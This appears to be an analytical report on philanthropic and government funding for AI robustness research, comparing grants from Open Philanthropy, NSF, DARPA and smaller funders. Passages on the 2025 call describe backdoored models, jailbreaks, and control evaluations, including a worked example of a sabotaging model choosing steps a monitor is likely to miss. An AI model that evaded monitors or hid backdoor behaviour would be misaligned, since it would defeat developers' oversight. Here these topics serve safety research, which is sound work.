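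Some of this is expected in a small field where the best people know one another. It also suggests that the investigators relied more on reputation and personal knowledge than on open competition, since Open Philanthropy does not seem to have issued a public call for these grants. A funder that works this way makes few obviously bad choices, but it is less likely to find researchers at unfamiliar universities or researchers who think the whole approach is mistaken.

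The field had a history of defences that failed within months, and Open Philanthropy supported the people who broke them as well as the people who built them. That part of the choice was good regardless of any theory of AI risk, because Wagner, Hein and Brendel were unusually well placed to notice if the other grantees' defences did not work.

Two explanations fit the pattern, and both probably played a part. Open Philanthropy may have expected the research itself to make advanced AI safer, as its announcements imply. Or it may mainly have wanted respected professors and promising young researchers to think of their work as part of AI safety, as in the strategy Dewey described in 2017. Open Philanthropy's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* later described the early years as a time of building institutions and supporting "talent pipelines".

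The similar sums and the lack of published projects suggest the second explanation. A funder that cared mostly about particular results would probably pay more for expensive projects, while $100,000 a year for each professor looks more like support for a person or a relationship. Half of the money went to people at the start of their careers, which also fits. But Open Philanthropy did not mention field-building in the robustness announcements, although it did when it renewed Liang's grant, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*. Mądry's grant, more than four times the usual size, also looks like a bet on one group's research.

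## What has Open Philanthropy paid robustness researchers for since language models became the main concern?

In October 2021, two months after the grants to Jia and Raghunathan, Open Philanthropy opened a public competition for alignment research and published much more explicit terms than it had for the robustness groups. Its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million for projects of up to two years. Applicants had to set out their planned steps and what they hoped to learn. They also had to explain how the result would help prevent particular failures, or otherwise make it less likely that power-seeking AI systems would take most of humanity's influence over the future. Winners had to submit a three-page report every six months. Open Philanthropy would not renew the grants, though it might invite outstanding grantees to apply for larger ones.

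In 2017 Open Philanthropy had funded Liang while it still disagreed with him about which problems mattered, and planned to debate this with him over four years. This time it opened its call for proposals with a view of the risk written by Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal. They thought researchers who understood their view would do more useful work, but warned that others at Open Philanthropy might not share it.

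### Robustness under another name

The final call kept the earlier draft's four research directions, none of which was adversarial robustness. It addressed unfamiliar data through Beckstead and Bergal's worry about "competent misgeneralization", their term for systems that stay capable in new conditions but pursue the wrong objective.

A delivery robot trained only in buildings where the reception desk is beside the front door may learn to look for the desk or to look for the door, and its behaviour in training will be the same either way. In a building with the desk on the third floor, a robot that has learned to look for doors will still avoid every obstacle but leave the parcel in the wrong place. Most of the research on distribution shift described so far concerns a different failure, in which a system just becomes less accurate, such as a tumour detector given slides from an unfamiliar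 hospital.

Human attackers had no obvious place in the call, because Beckstead and Bergal described the AI system itself as the adversary. Jacob Steinhardt could have helped a robustness group fit its work to the call. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021) names him as a co-author of the direction on measuring risks.

Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists $16,604,737 in awards from April 2022, about three times what the twelve robustness grantees of 2021 had received. It names 24 recipients, nearly all at universities. Eight worked on truthful AI, seven on human feedback, six on interpretability (working out what happens inside a network) and two on measuring risks, with one listed under "other". None of the twelve robustness grantees is among them. Perhaps few applied, since most had just received three years of funding.

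### The last grants of the older kind

Open Philanthropy also made a few more grants like its earlier ones. In July 2022 it gave Carnegie Mellon $343,235 over three years for Raghunathan's research on adversarial examples. She had been a postdoctoral researcher when she received her 2021 grant and was now a professor, so the money probably helped her start a group. In January 2023 it gave UC Santa Cruz $114,000 for salaries and other costs of two graduate students in Xie's laboratory. That is $57,000 per student, roughly enough for one year by Open Philanthropy's 2017 estimate of $60,000.

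Matthias Bethge at Tübingen received $575,000 in February 2023 for work on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", wording Open Philanthropy had also used in 2021. He had developed the attack on models' final answers with Brendel and Rauber. His grant and the earlier ones to Brendel and Hein brought Tübingen's total to $1,465,000, slightly more than Mądry had received at MIT. Only the smaller of the two other new projects was explicitly about language models. Open Philanthropy gave Purdue University $170,000 for Xiangyu Zhang's research on making them more robust to attacks.

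These four grants came to $1.2 million, less than a quarter of the 2021 total. Raghunathan and Xie seem to be the only 2021 grantees who received further grants for robustness. Xie's original three-year grant still had a year to run, so his new one was not quite a renewal. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have renewed the grants to Mądry, Wagner, Song, Kolter, Hein, Schmidt, Brendel, Tsipras, Santurkar or Jia, and it gave no reason. Some of them may not have asked for more, or may have moved to work that needed no philanthropic money, so the lack of renewals is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy was disappointed. Open Philanthropy was also supporting university research through a joint programme with the US National Science Foundation.

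### The 2025 call

Open Philanthropy named robustness as a priority again in 2025. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) described plans to spend about $40 million over five months on technical safety research, and listed 21 research areas in five groups, beginning with adversarial machine learning. Four of the eight areas that Open Philanthropy marked as favourites were in that first group. It did not say how much it would spend on each area, and acknowledged that the list leaned towards subjects its staff knew well.

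Projects had to study large language models or plausibly apply to them. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. Professors starting a laboratory and graduate students who needed computing time could apply. Open Philanthropy capped overhead at 10% of direct costs, but would consider giving the money as a gift if a university waived overhead on gifts. A university that could not accept the cap on a sponsored project might therefore still be able to accept a gift.

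Open Philanthropy gave a much fuller reason for this work than it had in 2021. One team tries to make an AI system follow a safety rule very reliably, and another searches for unusual cases in which the system breaks the rule. Open Philanthropy thought this kind of testing was necessary to keep the probability of catastrophic failure low. It thought AI systems might soon do most of the work of today's office professionals, and worried that they could develop goals of their own. It also wanted methods that would still work on systems far more capable than people, and doubted that existing methods would.

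### Mistakes and competent violations

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to the 21 areas, distinguished mistakes from "competent violations". A chatbot that misreads a question makes a mistake, while an AI agent that carries out a forbidden task over many steps, adapting when something goes wrong, commits a competent violation. On jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment, Open Philanthropy wanted only research on competent violations because it expected mistakes to become rarer as models improved.

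This rule would have excluded much of the older research, because a classifier that mislabels a panda isn't pursuing a goal. The expectation behind the rule is reasonable for ordinary mistakes but less convincing for those an attacker chooses. Image classifiers have improved greatly, yet Rando and colleagues consider the small-change problem largely unsolved. Some mistakes are also dangerous in themselves, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit. Still, a funder concerned about AI systems that pursue harmful goals has good reason to prefer evidence about goals.

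Open Philanthropy also preferred misbehaviour that nobody had tried to provoke. It described this as being more interested in safety than in security. One difficulty is deciding which inputs count as natural, and it suggested perplexity as a possible measure. Perplexity is how surprising a language model finds a piece of text. If the model gives the n words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each based on the words before it, then

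$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

If each word has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A string of gibberish found by an automated attack might have a probability of 1 in 10,000 for each word, and so a perplexity of 10,000. A limit of 100 would exclude the gibberish, restricting text roughly as ε restricts changes to pixels. But a fluent request for something harmful also has low perplexity, so the measure can't separate accidents from attacks. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to work out better definitions.

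### Attacking a model from the inside

Another favourite topic was alternatives to adversarial training, the method that Mądry's group had made standard for images. According to Open Philanthropy, adversarial training protects language models poorly against new kinds of attack and damages their general abilities. Searching all possible prompts for the ones that cause harm may also become infeasible.

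Latent adversarial training avoids that search by altering the model's internal state. Let h be the part of the network that turns a prompt x into a list of internal numbers, called activations, and g the part that turns activations into an answer. One way to write the problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

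where y is the answer the developer wants, such as a refusal. This is the formula of Mądry and colleagues with the change δ moved from the input to the activations.

The weakness is that the limit ε is the same for every activation. Suppose that across real prompts one activation typically varies by 10 and another by 0.1. With ε = 1, the attack can change the first by only a tenth of its usual variation but the second by ten times its usual variation, perhaps into a state that no prompt could produce. The model then trains against impossible attacks while missing larger changes that real prompts could cause. Open Philanthropy suggested scaling the limit to how activations actually vary, which in this example might allow changes of 5 and 0.05.

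Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, later funded a project on this problem. The University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant to improve safety* describes work from March 2026 to July 2027 that will limit the attack to internal states that real inputs can reach. The team hopes this will make models harder to misuse without making them refuse too many harmless requests. The university does not say whether the $371,000 came from the 2025 call, but the project closely matches the suggestion. Li and Gal are working with Stephen Casper of MIT, a former Buterin fellow. Open Philanthropy had supported his own project on latent adversarial training with $45,000.

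### Models that may be working against their makers

In research on backdoors, one team builds a model that behaves well until a secret trigger appears in its input, and another tries to detect or repair it. Open Philanthropy compared this to a challenge trial in medicine, where researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. If standard safety training cannot remove a planted fault, it might also fail to remove one that arose by itself. Open Philanthropy cited an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which adversarial training failed to remove backdoors and sometimes made them worse, and wanted to know whether the result would hold in other settings.

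Anudeep Das, a graduate student at the University of Waterloo, received $58,100 to study backdoors that are hard to detect and that persist through frequent model updates, according to the university's *Anudeep Das and collaborators awarded $58,100 USD from Open Philanthropy* (2025). The project fits the call but may not have been funded through it.

Control evaluations assume that the model is already trying to sabotage its developers and test whether safeguards, such as monitoring by people or other AI systems, would stop it. Stopping sabotage can be easier than preventing jailbreaks. Suppose sabotage takes ten steps and a monitor has a 30% chance of catching each one. If those chances are independent, the model completes all ten undetected only 2.8% of the time. By contrast, someone whose jailbreak attempts each succeed 3% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once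 in 100 attempts. A monitor that misses most steps may therefore be useful against a model that must avoid being caught even once, but a capable model might learn to choose steps that the monitor is likely to miss.

Open Philanthropy also wanted ways to estimate the probability of failures too rare to find by random testing, a topic it listed outside the adversarial group. Researchers would use knowledge of the model's activations to make the estimate without finding an input that causes the failure.

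### Making a model forget

Both university awards in this field that Good Ventures attributes to the call were for robust unlearning, the one adversarial topic that Open Philanthropy did not mark as a favourite. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Mellon University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques* records $584,108 over two years from May 2025 for research led by Virginia Smith and Steven Wu. Its *Michigan State University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques* records $484,000 over two years for three professors at different universities and three graduate students.

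The aim is to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so thoroughly that someone who steals the model cannot recover it. Training the model to refuse is not enough, because a thief can retrain it to stop refusing. Open Philanthropy gave the example of virology, which might help someone make a biological weapon. It also suggested removing what a model knows about how companies monitor it, so the same technique might protect against both misuse by people and sabotage by the model.

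In the test that Open Philanthropy preferred, researchers remove, say, 1,000 facts from a model. They give an attacking team the complete model and 800 of those facts, and let the team retrain the model in any way it likes. They then test the model on the other 200. If each question has four possible answers, random guessing would score about 25%. A score of 80% would show that the knowledge was still in the model, provided nobody could have worked out the 200 facts from the 800. In the studies that Open Philanthropy cited, existing methods of removing knowledge failed badly.

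### A new theory or a new target?

In their 2025 essay on Open Philanthropy's approach to AI safety, Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen wrote that in the early years it gave grantees a lot of flexibility and funded people who disagreed about the risks. They called this "a feature of our approach, not a bug", and did not present the change as a reversal. The approach they describe fits the Liang grant well and may also explain why the 2021 robustness grants came without published projects.

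Berger and Oehlsen described adversarial robustness as one way to keep users away from dangerous capabilities. The guide to the 2025 call gave more weight to misbehaviour that no user intended. These reasons are compatible, but they favour different research. A funder worried about misuse would pay for defences against determined attackers, while one worried about misalignment would pay for research on what agents do when nobody is attacking them.

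Open Philanthropy probably still believed that ordinary testing misses rare and serious failures, and that people should search for them deliberately. Catherine Olsson had built her 2018 contest on that belief before she joined. Open Philanthropy's view of which failures matter did change. In 2021 a robustness group could win support for studying why classifiers make mistakes, but by 2025 the preferred subject was a language model that competently breaks its developers' rules. The change went beyond moving from pictures to text, because a study of chatbots that merely give wrong answers under attack would also have been a poor fit for the jailbreak topic.

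Open Philanthropy still hoped to recruit researchers. In 2025 it encouraged applications from people who had "barely thought about" the topics, and said that many researchers had already switched to safety and done influential work. It also gave UC Berkeley $100,000 for a training course in AI red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. Another request for proposals may follow, since MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes placements with the funder's technical team, lists writing part of one as a possible task.

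## Which other safety-motivated funders supported university robustness work?

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of academic computer science, invited proposals for research on safe machine learning. The call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million to pass on to the grant winners. If that was its whole contribution, philanthropy paid for a quarter of the programme and the government paid for the rest.

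Open Philanthropy wanted ways to guarantee the safety of machine-learning systems, and counted the grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. Michael Littman, who directed one of the NSF divisions involved, gave Federal News Network a more everyday reason, which was that he wanted software that stays safe as it adapts to new data. The call covers both concerns. It lists unwanted behaviour such as crashes and wrong predictions, but also "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal had called competent misgeneralization in 2021.

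NSF ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries, so the new money was for robustness to unfamiliar and extreme conditions. The exclusion is surprising because Open Philanthropy, which co-funded the programme, had given $5.4 million for adversarial robustness two years earlier. NSF gave no reason, but it may have wanted to avoid overlap, since Littman mentioned that it had other programmes for AI and computer security.

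### What applicants had to promise

NSF required applicants to state in plain English what "safe" meant for their whole system and what that safety assumed about the system's surroundings. They also had to propose a way to measure how far the system met that standard, and a plan to check the method by simulation or on a working system. If a proposal lacked any required section, NSF returned it without review. It offered up to $800,000 over three years for smaller projects and up to $1.5 million over four years for larger ones, which had to include experiments on an actual system.

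The assumptions matter because ordinary testing proves little about rare failures. If a system passes n randomly chosen tests without a failure, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, a self-driving system might still fail in up to 3 of every 10,000 manoeuvres. A fleet making a million manoeuvres a day could have up to 300 failures a day, and this limit holds only if the roads resemble the tests.

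NSF also excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better accuracy on standard tasks. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, an announcement on the online forum LessWrong, interpreted this as excluding research that would substantially advance AI capabilities. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that a project could still qualify even if it improved a model's awareness of its own situation or produced insights more useful for capabilities than for safety. The commenter's narrower reading of the exclusion fits NSF's wording better.

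NSF reviewed the proposals and decided which to fund. Its programme officers usually consult three to ten outside experts on each proposal. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the process, read proposals and anonymous reviews, and see the winners' annual reports. Their employees could not take part in a proposal, even by writing a letter of support.

### The winning projects

NSF chose 11 projects in the first round and gave them $10.9 million, an average of about $990,000 each. That is three times Open Philanthropy's usual robustness grant in 2021, though several awards went to more than one university. Judging by NSF's short summaries, seven of the projects were mainly about robustness or verification.

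| Universities | Aim |
|---|---|
| Wisconsin–Madison | Detect data unlike the training data while a system is in use |
| Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | Keep power systems safe under distribution shift, and test them against rare events |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Let autonomous systems adapt to unexpected changes and unknown obstacles |
| Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | Balance safety against the need to collect data in unknown environments |
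| Virginia | Find rare but realistic situations in which self-driving software fails, and correct the software |
| Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Assess and verify the safety of autonomous systems in uncertain environments |
| UCLA, Illinois | Verify and enforce safety limits on AI that generates sequences |

The Virginia project is similar to adversarial training. A program searches for situations that make the software fail, and the researchers then improve the software to handle them. The project presumably qualified for funding because the adversary exists only in the test.

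A second Pennsylvania project used the same idea, but it is not in the table because its main subject is how robots learn. The team planned to teach a robot to cook pasta and set a table, using logical rules and visual examples of what it must and must not do. GRASP Lab's *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* describes plans to build laboratory situations that would expose any failure the robot would have in a home. One of the four investigators was Eric Wong, who had developed certified defences with Zico Kolter. A researcher known for adversarial robustness could therefore join the programme as part of a team working on a different problem.

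NSF also funded research on language models. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) reports an $800,000 award to Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at Illinois, probably from the second round. They wanted models to recognise unfamiliar inputs and rare events, and to answer similar questions consistently. They planned to measure inconsistency with optimal transport, which calculates the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into another. If a model answers "yes" 90% of the time to one wording of a question and 50% of the time to another, 40% of the probability has to move. Their examples of harm were wrong diagnoses and misleading news articles, which are much less severe than the catastrophes that concerned Open Philanthropy.

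### Why co-funding is a different bet

By paying NSF, Open Philanthropy reached researchers its own staff had mostly missed. The 11 first-round projects involved 15 institutions, and only Berkeley was also one of the eight universities that had received Open Philanthropy's 2021 robustness grants. The researchers also came from different fields, mostly control theory, formal methods, or the study of computer systems that control physical machines, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). Outside reviewers are also less likely than a small philanthropic team to favour people they already know.

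In return, Open Philanthropy gave up control over which projects were chosen. Only two of the first 11 were explicitly about AI that generates text or other sequences, including a Harvard project on mathematical assurances for systems like ChatGPT. Most of the rest dealt with robots, vehicles or power systems. Several would have had trouble qualifying for Open Philanthropy's own 2025 call, which focused on language models. The timing was unlucky, since much of the planning probably took place before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. According to the LessWrong announcement, the NSF call followed "a year of negotiation". A private funder can change its priorities within months, but NSF had promised awards of up to four years.

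Funding research through NSF also costs more, because NSF set no special limit on overhead, while Open Philanthropy capped it at 10% in its own calls for proposals.

The attraction was the government's $15 million. If NSF would otherwise have spent that on AI research unrelated to safety, Open Philanthropy's $5 million led to $20 million of safety research. If NSF would have run a $15 million safety programme alone, the contribution added only $5 million, and if NSF would have funded the full $20 million itself, it added nothing. The LessWrong announcement called Open Philanthropy's support "essential", which favours the first possibility, but it was a note of thanks and didn't explain what NSF would have done without the money.

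NSF required the winners to meet every year, so the programme could also build a community. In February 2025 they met at the University of Pennsylvania with outside specialists, including some in machine-learning theory and language. One of the four working groups discussed attacks and defences, which the call had excluded. The workshop report criticises much robustness research for assuming narrow, artificial limits on the attacker, when in practice scenes are changed by rain, fog or people. It also calls for more research on attacks against AI agents that use tools. These priorities are closer to Open Philanthropy's later ones, but they don't show that the original winners had changed direction, because the organisers had invited the outside specialists to broaden the discussion.

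NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page listed the programme as archived in 2026. The last deadline was in January 2024, but some of the four-year projects could continue into 2028. GrantEngine, a website that republishes award notices, lists one award of up to $400,000 for a project that runs until July 2027 and uses small self-driving cars for its tests.

### A student and a new laboratory

The Long-Term Future Fund, which distributes donations mainly from people in effective altruism, worked on a much smaller scale. Its *May 2021* report lists $250,000 for Amon Elders to do a PhD with Michael Osborne, a machine-learning professor at Oxford. Elders was particularly interested in robustness and distribution shift, though he had not settled on a topic. Adam Gleave, a fund manager who won an Open Phil AI Fellowship the following year, wrote the explanation of the grant. Bergal chaired the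 fund, so its leadership overlapped with Open Philanthropy's staff.

Gleave explained that he was often reluctant to fund PhDs because most strong students can get money elsewhere, so those who apply to a small fund are disproportionately the ones whom other funders have rejected. If 50 strong and 50 weak students seek funding, and other funders support 45 of the strong students and 20 of the weak ones, only five of the remaining 35 applicants are strong. Elders was an exception because, as a non-UK citizen after Brexit, he was ineligible for most British funding. He had offers from Oxford, Cambridge and three other universities, and the money was important in securing a place.

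That makes the case for additional impact unusually good, though Gleave thought that PhD grants had usually only let students start earlier. His main worry about Elders was the choice of topic, because a student may drift towards subjects that matter little for the long-term future, and research interests can be "sticky" after the degree.

The fund also offered David Krueger up to $200,000 for students and computers at the laboratory he was starting at Cambridge. His work on safety included getting models to generalise to unfamiliar data, but he could spend the money as he chose. Gleave acknowledged that it might pay for a student the fund would not have picked. He accepted that risk because this freedom would let Krueger make quick offers to students with deadlines elsewhere, and because Krueger had good reason to recruit well.

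Gleave expected students from a safety-focused laboratory to need six months to a year less preparation after graduating. He thought the largest benefit, though uncertain, might be drawing in AI researchers with no connection to effective altruism. At the time, he considered Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley the only academic laboratory with enough people working on technical safety.

The payment to Krueger is a rare published example of one safety funder's money replacing another's. The Long-Term Future Fund expected the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money largely from Jaan Tallinn, to support him too. The two agreed that the first $120,000 of any such grant would go back to the Long-Term Future Fund. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $150,000, Krueger would have $230,000 in total, not the $350,000 reached by adding the two announced grants. The repaid $120,000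 would be available for other projects.

### Computing time and prizes

Krueger's new department had only about two graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train most AI models) per student. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director, Dan Hendrycks, had been an Open Phil AI Fellow, offered academics free computing time because, it said, many researchers outside industry could not otherwise do advanced safety research. Its *Compute Cluster* page describes 256 A100 GPUs and a team to help people use them.

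The dollar value of this support is not public, but at a hypothetical rental price of $2 per processor-hour, a full year's use of the cluster would cost about $4.5 million. According to *AISN #45*, the Center for AI Safety's review of 2024, the cluster had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers in total, including 77 papers from that year.

Two of the papers were clearly about adversarial robustness. One, on jailbreaking language models, came from Cihang Xie's group at UC Santa Cruz, which Open Philanthropy had also supported. The other, on latent adversarial training, was by Stephen Casper and colleagues at MIT. Casper also had the Buterin fellowship and the Open Philanthropy grant already described, so three safety funders might reasonably claim some credit for his research. The 109 papers therefore can't be counted as extra research that the cluster alone made possible.

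By April 2025 the Center for AI Safety was no longer taking applications for its compute cluster. It had already been favouring professors because capacity was limited, according to its form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to influence which kinds of robustness people studied. Its *Field Building* page lists three best-paper prizes at the 2022 European Conference on Computer Vision for research on threats beyond small changes to pixels, including attacks that people can see. The Center also ran a safety workshop the same year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and a contest there to detect hidden functions planted in neural networks.

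### What each kind of support can change

Funding can make the most difference to a student without a PhD place, such as Elders. It can determine whether he starts in a particular year, and with whom, but it has little influence on what he studies afterwards. Funding for a new laboratory has a longer-lasting effect because the professor's interests shape the choices of successive students. An established professor with several sponsors has less reason to change subject for a similar sum.

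Free computing time mostly changes the scale of a project. A professor who already wants to study jailbreaks can test large models instead of small ones, and may take up a question that had been too expensive. The Center could also check that the topic fitted before granting access, which is harder with an unrestricted gift. But computing time doesn't cover a student's stipend, and it can free a group's own machines for other work.

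A prize comes after the work, so it can affect the choice of problem only if researchers know about it early and think they might win. A hypothetical $10,000 prize with a one-in-twenty chance of success is worth $500 on average, less than 1% of Open Philanthropy's estimate of a student's annual cost. Few professors would start a new line of research for that. But recognition at a major conference might sway a group already deciding between small pixel changes and visible attacks. A contest can have more influence because the organisers supply a defined problem, which makes the work easier to start.

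By working with NSF, Open Philanthropy could influence the terms of a large competition before anyone applied. As with any new funding, professors had an incentive to describe existing plans as safety research. But they also had to define safety precisely, state their assumptions and show how they would test the result. A control theorist who already worked on robots could meet those conditions without changing fields, but might have to add some work on how the robot behaves when the assumptions fail.

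## Would the work have been funded anyway by DARPA, NSF or industry?

Safety-motivated funders were never the only ones paying for robustness research. When Open Philanthropy made its twelve robustness grants in 2021, DARPA, the US military's research agency, was already running a programme on the same problem, with a much larger annual budget. The grants may therefore have paid for work that would have happened anyway. That depends partly on the size of the public programmes, but more on what each laboratory would have done without the grant.

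### The public programmes

DARPA issued its call for proposals for the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme in February 2019. It illustrated the danger with a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car would read it as a 45 mph speed limit (DARPA, 2019). The example probably comes from the sticker experiment in a paper that Dawn Song, one of the 2021 grantees, had co-written.

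According to DARPA's *GARD*, existing defences worked only against particular attacks, and researchers often tested them with simple measures that might not matter for security. DARPA wanted defences against broad categories of attack, a theory of why models are vulnerable, and tests based on realistic scenarios. Much of this work would have suited the groups that Open Philanthropy chose.

DARPA's budget request of March 2019 lists $6.1 million for GARD in fiscal year 2019 and a request for $17.2 million for 2020. (A US fiscal year starts in the previous October.) By 2024 the programme was ending. DARPA had requested $10 million for that fiscal year and nothing for 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

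DARPA also paid for research on verification and distribution shift. Its Assured Autonomy programme sought safety guarantees for vehicles and other machines that use machine learning in uncertain surroundings. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists plans for 2020 that include proofs of safety that scale to larger systems, and monitors that detect when conditions drift from the training data. These resemble the projects that André Platzer and Percy Liang had proposed to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. A smaller DARPA effort was to begin work on AI that handles "unknown unknowns", the phrase Thomas Dietterich had used for his 2015 project.

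IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a third programme, TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Jacobellis and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme's subject as malicious backdoors hidden in AI models. Research teams built detectors and tested them on purpose-built data sets, and IARPA posted the scores on a public leaderboard. IARPA was funding backdoor detection before Open Philanthropy listed backdoors among its favourite topics in 2025. IARPA was worried about deliberate tampering, while Open Philanthropy was also interested in faults that arise without it.

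NSF gave the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, which began in 2018, $9.98 million over five years. Penn State, which led it, said the centre aimed to understand the security risks of machine learning and find ways to measure and reduce them. Its seven named researchers included Song and Liang.

The centre was the largest award in a batch of more than 225 new NSF projects on cybersecurity, worth $78.2 million in total, according to UC San Diego's *$10M Grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. The other projects averaged about $300,000 each, slightly less than Open Philanthropy's usual robustness grant of $330,000. So an American professor of computer security could apply to NSF for a similar sum, though only some of those projects concerned AI.

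The table sets the two DARPA budgets beside Open Philanthropy's grants specifically for robustness, in millions of dollars.

| Year | GARD | Assured Autonomy | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0 | 15.7 | 0 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 17.5 | 0 |
| 2020 | 17.2 (requested) | 25.6 (requested) | 0 |
| 2021 | — | — | 5.4 |
| 2022–23 | — | — | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 10.0 (requested) | — | — |
| 2025 | 0 (requested) | — | at least 1.1 |

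(A dash means that the figure is unconfirmed. The DARPA columns use fiscal years. Open Philanthropy's column leaves out grants that covered robustness among other topics, such as Liang's, as well as its $5 million contribution to NSF. The 2025 figure is for the two awards on robust unlearning.)

Most of the 2021 grants lasted three years, so they provided about $1.8 million a year. DARPA's 2020 budget request for GARD was nearly ten times that. Assuming GARD's budget was between $10 million and $17.2 million in each of the three years with missing figures, the whole programme cost between $63 million and $85 million. The 2021 grants would then equal between a sixteenth and a twelfth of the cost of GARD alone.

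### What reached one laboratory

These totals overstate the difference for a single professor. The University of Maryland's share of GARD was $3.1 million over four years, for six researchers to work on defences, mathematical guarantees and theory, and on systems that nobody had yet attacked in this way, such as copyright detectors and stock-trading bots (University of Maryland's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*). An equal split would give each researcher about $129,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's usual grant gave one professor $110,000.

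After overhead, the Open Philanthropy grantee may even have had more to spend on research than the Maryland researcher. At a hypothetical overhead rate of 60%, the Maryland researcher would have about $81,000 a year left for research. At the 10% that Open Philanthropy allowed in its calls for proposals, its grantee would have $100,000. An Open Philanthropy grant could be about as large as one researcher's share of a DARPA team award, even though DARPA's total budget was much larger.

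Some of DARPA's money also went to companies. Intel was the prime contractor for a four-year GARD project with Georgia Tech. IBM, Google Research and two other organisations outside the universities helped the University of Chicago produce GARD's shared software and data. Universities therefore received less than the budget figures. But these companies also had their own researchers working on the problem and made some of the results public, so industry could have made some of the discoveries that a university group might have made.

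### Groups with several sponsors

A paper's acknowledgements usually name its sponsors, so they are a good place to look for overlapping support. For example, the paper by Dietterich's group on detecting unfamiliar species credited three sponsors, listed in the table below. The other entries come from announcements, an author list and a laboratory's web page. These sources show that the other support existed, but not which papers it paid for.

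| Researcher | Safety-motivated funder | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn Song, UC Berkeley | Open Philanthropy (2021) | NSF's Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | Future of Life Institute (2015), Open Philanthropy (2017 and 2021) | NSF's Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning |
| Wieland Brendel, Tübingen | Open Philanthropy (2021) | Tübingen AI Center (from 2018), Emmy Noether group (2020), Max Planck group (2022), Hector fellowship (2023) |
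| Xiangyu Zhang, Purdue | Open Philanthropy | IARPA's TrojAI |
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Future of Life Institute (2015) | A government grant and Huawei |

Only Song and Brendel were among the twelve robustness grantees of 2021. Counting the acknowledgements in all the grantees' papers would probably add more names, since leading groups rarely depend on one sponsor.

Song is the clearest example of a professor who could probably have done the work without the grant. If the seven researchers at the NSF centre had shared its money equally, each would have received about $285,000 a year before overhead, more than twice what Open Philanthropy gave her. The centre's subject was also nearly the same as her grant's.

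When Open Philanthropy supported Brendel, he already led a group on robust machine learning under the Emmy Noether programme, a German scheme for researchers at the start of their independent careers. After the grant, he moved to a Max Planck institute and later won a fellowship endowed by the Hector foundation. Someone with that record was likely to find money for robustness research in Germany, though the two later posts don't show what funding he could have obtained in 2021.

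Xie's second grant, however, recorded in Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz* (2023), is weak evidence that the work would not have been funded otherwise. A professor with plenty of unrestricted money would have less need to ask for $114,000 to cover two students.

### A worked example of fungibility

Suppose a professor receives $330,000 over three years, of which the university keeps $30,000 as overhead. In 2017, Open Philanthropy expected a student to cost at least $60,000 a year. At that minimum, the remaining $300,000 would pay for five student-years.

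The number of additional student-years depends on what the professor would have done without the grant. Let G be the money left after overhead and c the annual cost of a student. Let f be the share of the work that other money would have covered, and r the share of that other money which, once the grant frees it, still goes to robustness research. The additional research is then

$$A = \frac{G}{c}\,\big[(1-f) + f r\big]$$

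The first term in the brackets is work that nobody else would have funded, and the second is extra robustness research funded with the freed money. The values of f and r below are assumptions, not estimates for any real group.

| Share that other money would have covered (f) | Extra student-years if freed money goes to other subjects (r = 0) | Extra student-years if half of it stays in robustness (r = 0.5) |
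|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 2.75 |

The same grant could therefore add between 0.5 and 4.5 student-years. If a student costs $90,000 a year, every figure falls by a third. Applying the r = 0 column to all twelve grants, and assuming that all the money left after 10% overhead went to students, gives between 8 and 65 additional student-years out of about 81.

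The table also shows that a grant can add a lot of robustness research even when f is high. If a professor would have found 90% of the money elsewhere but spends half of the freed money on more robustness research, the grant still adds more than half of the research it appears to fund.

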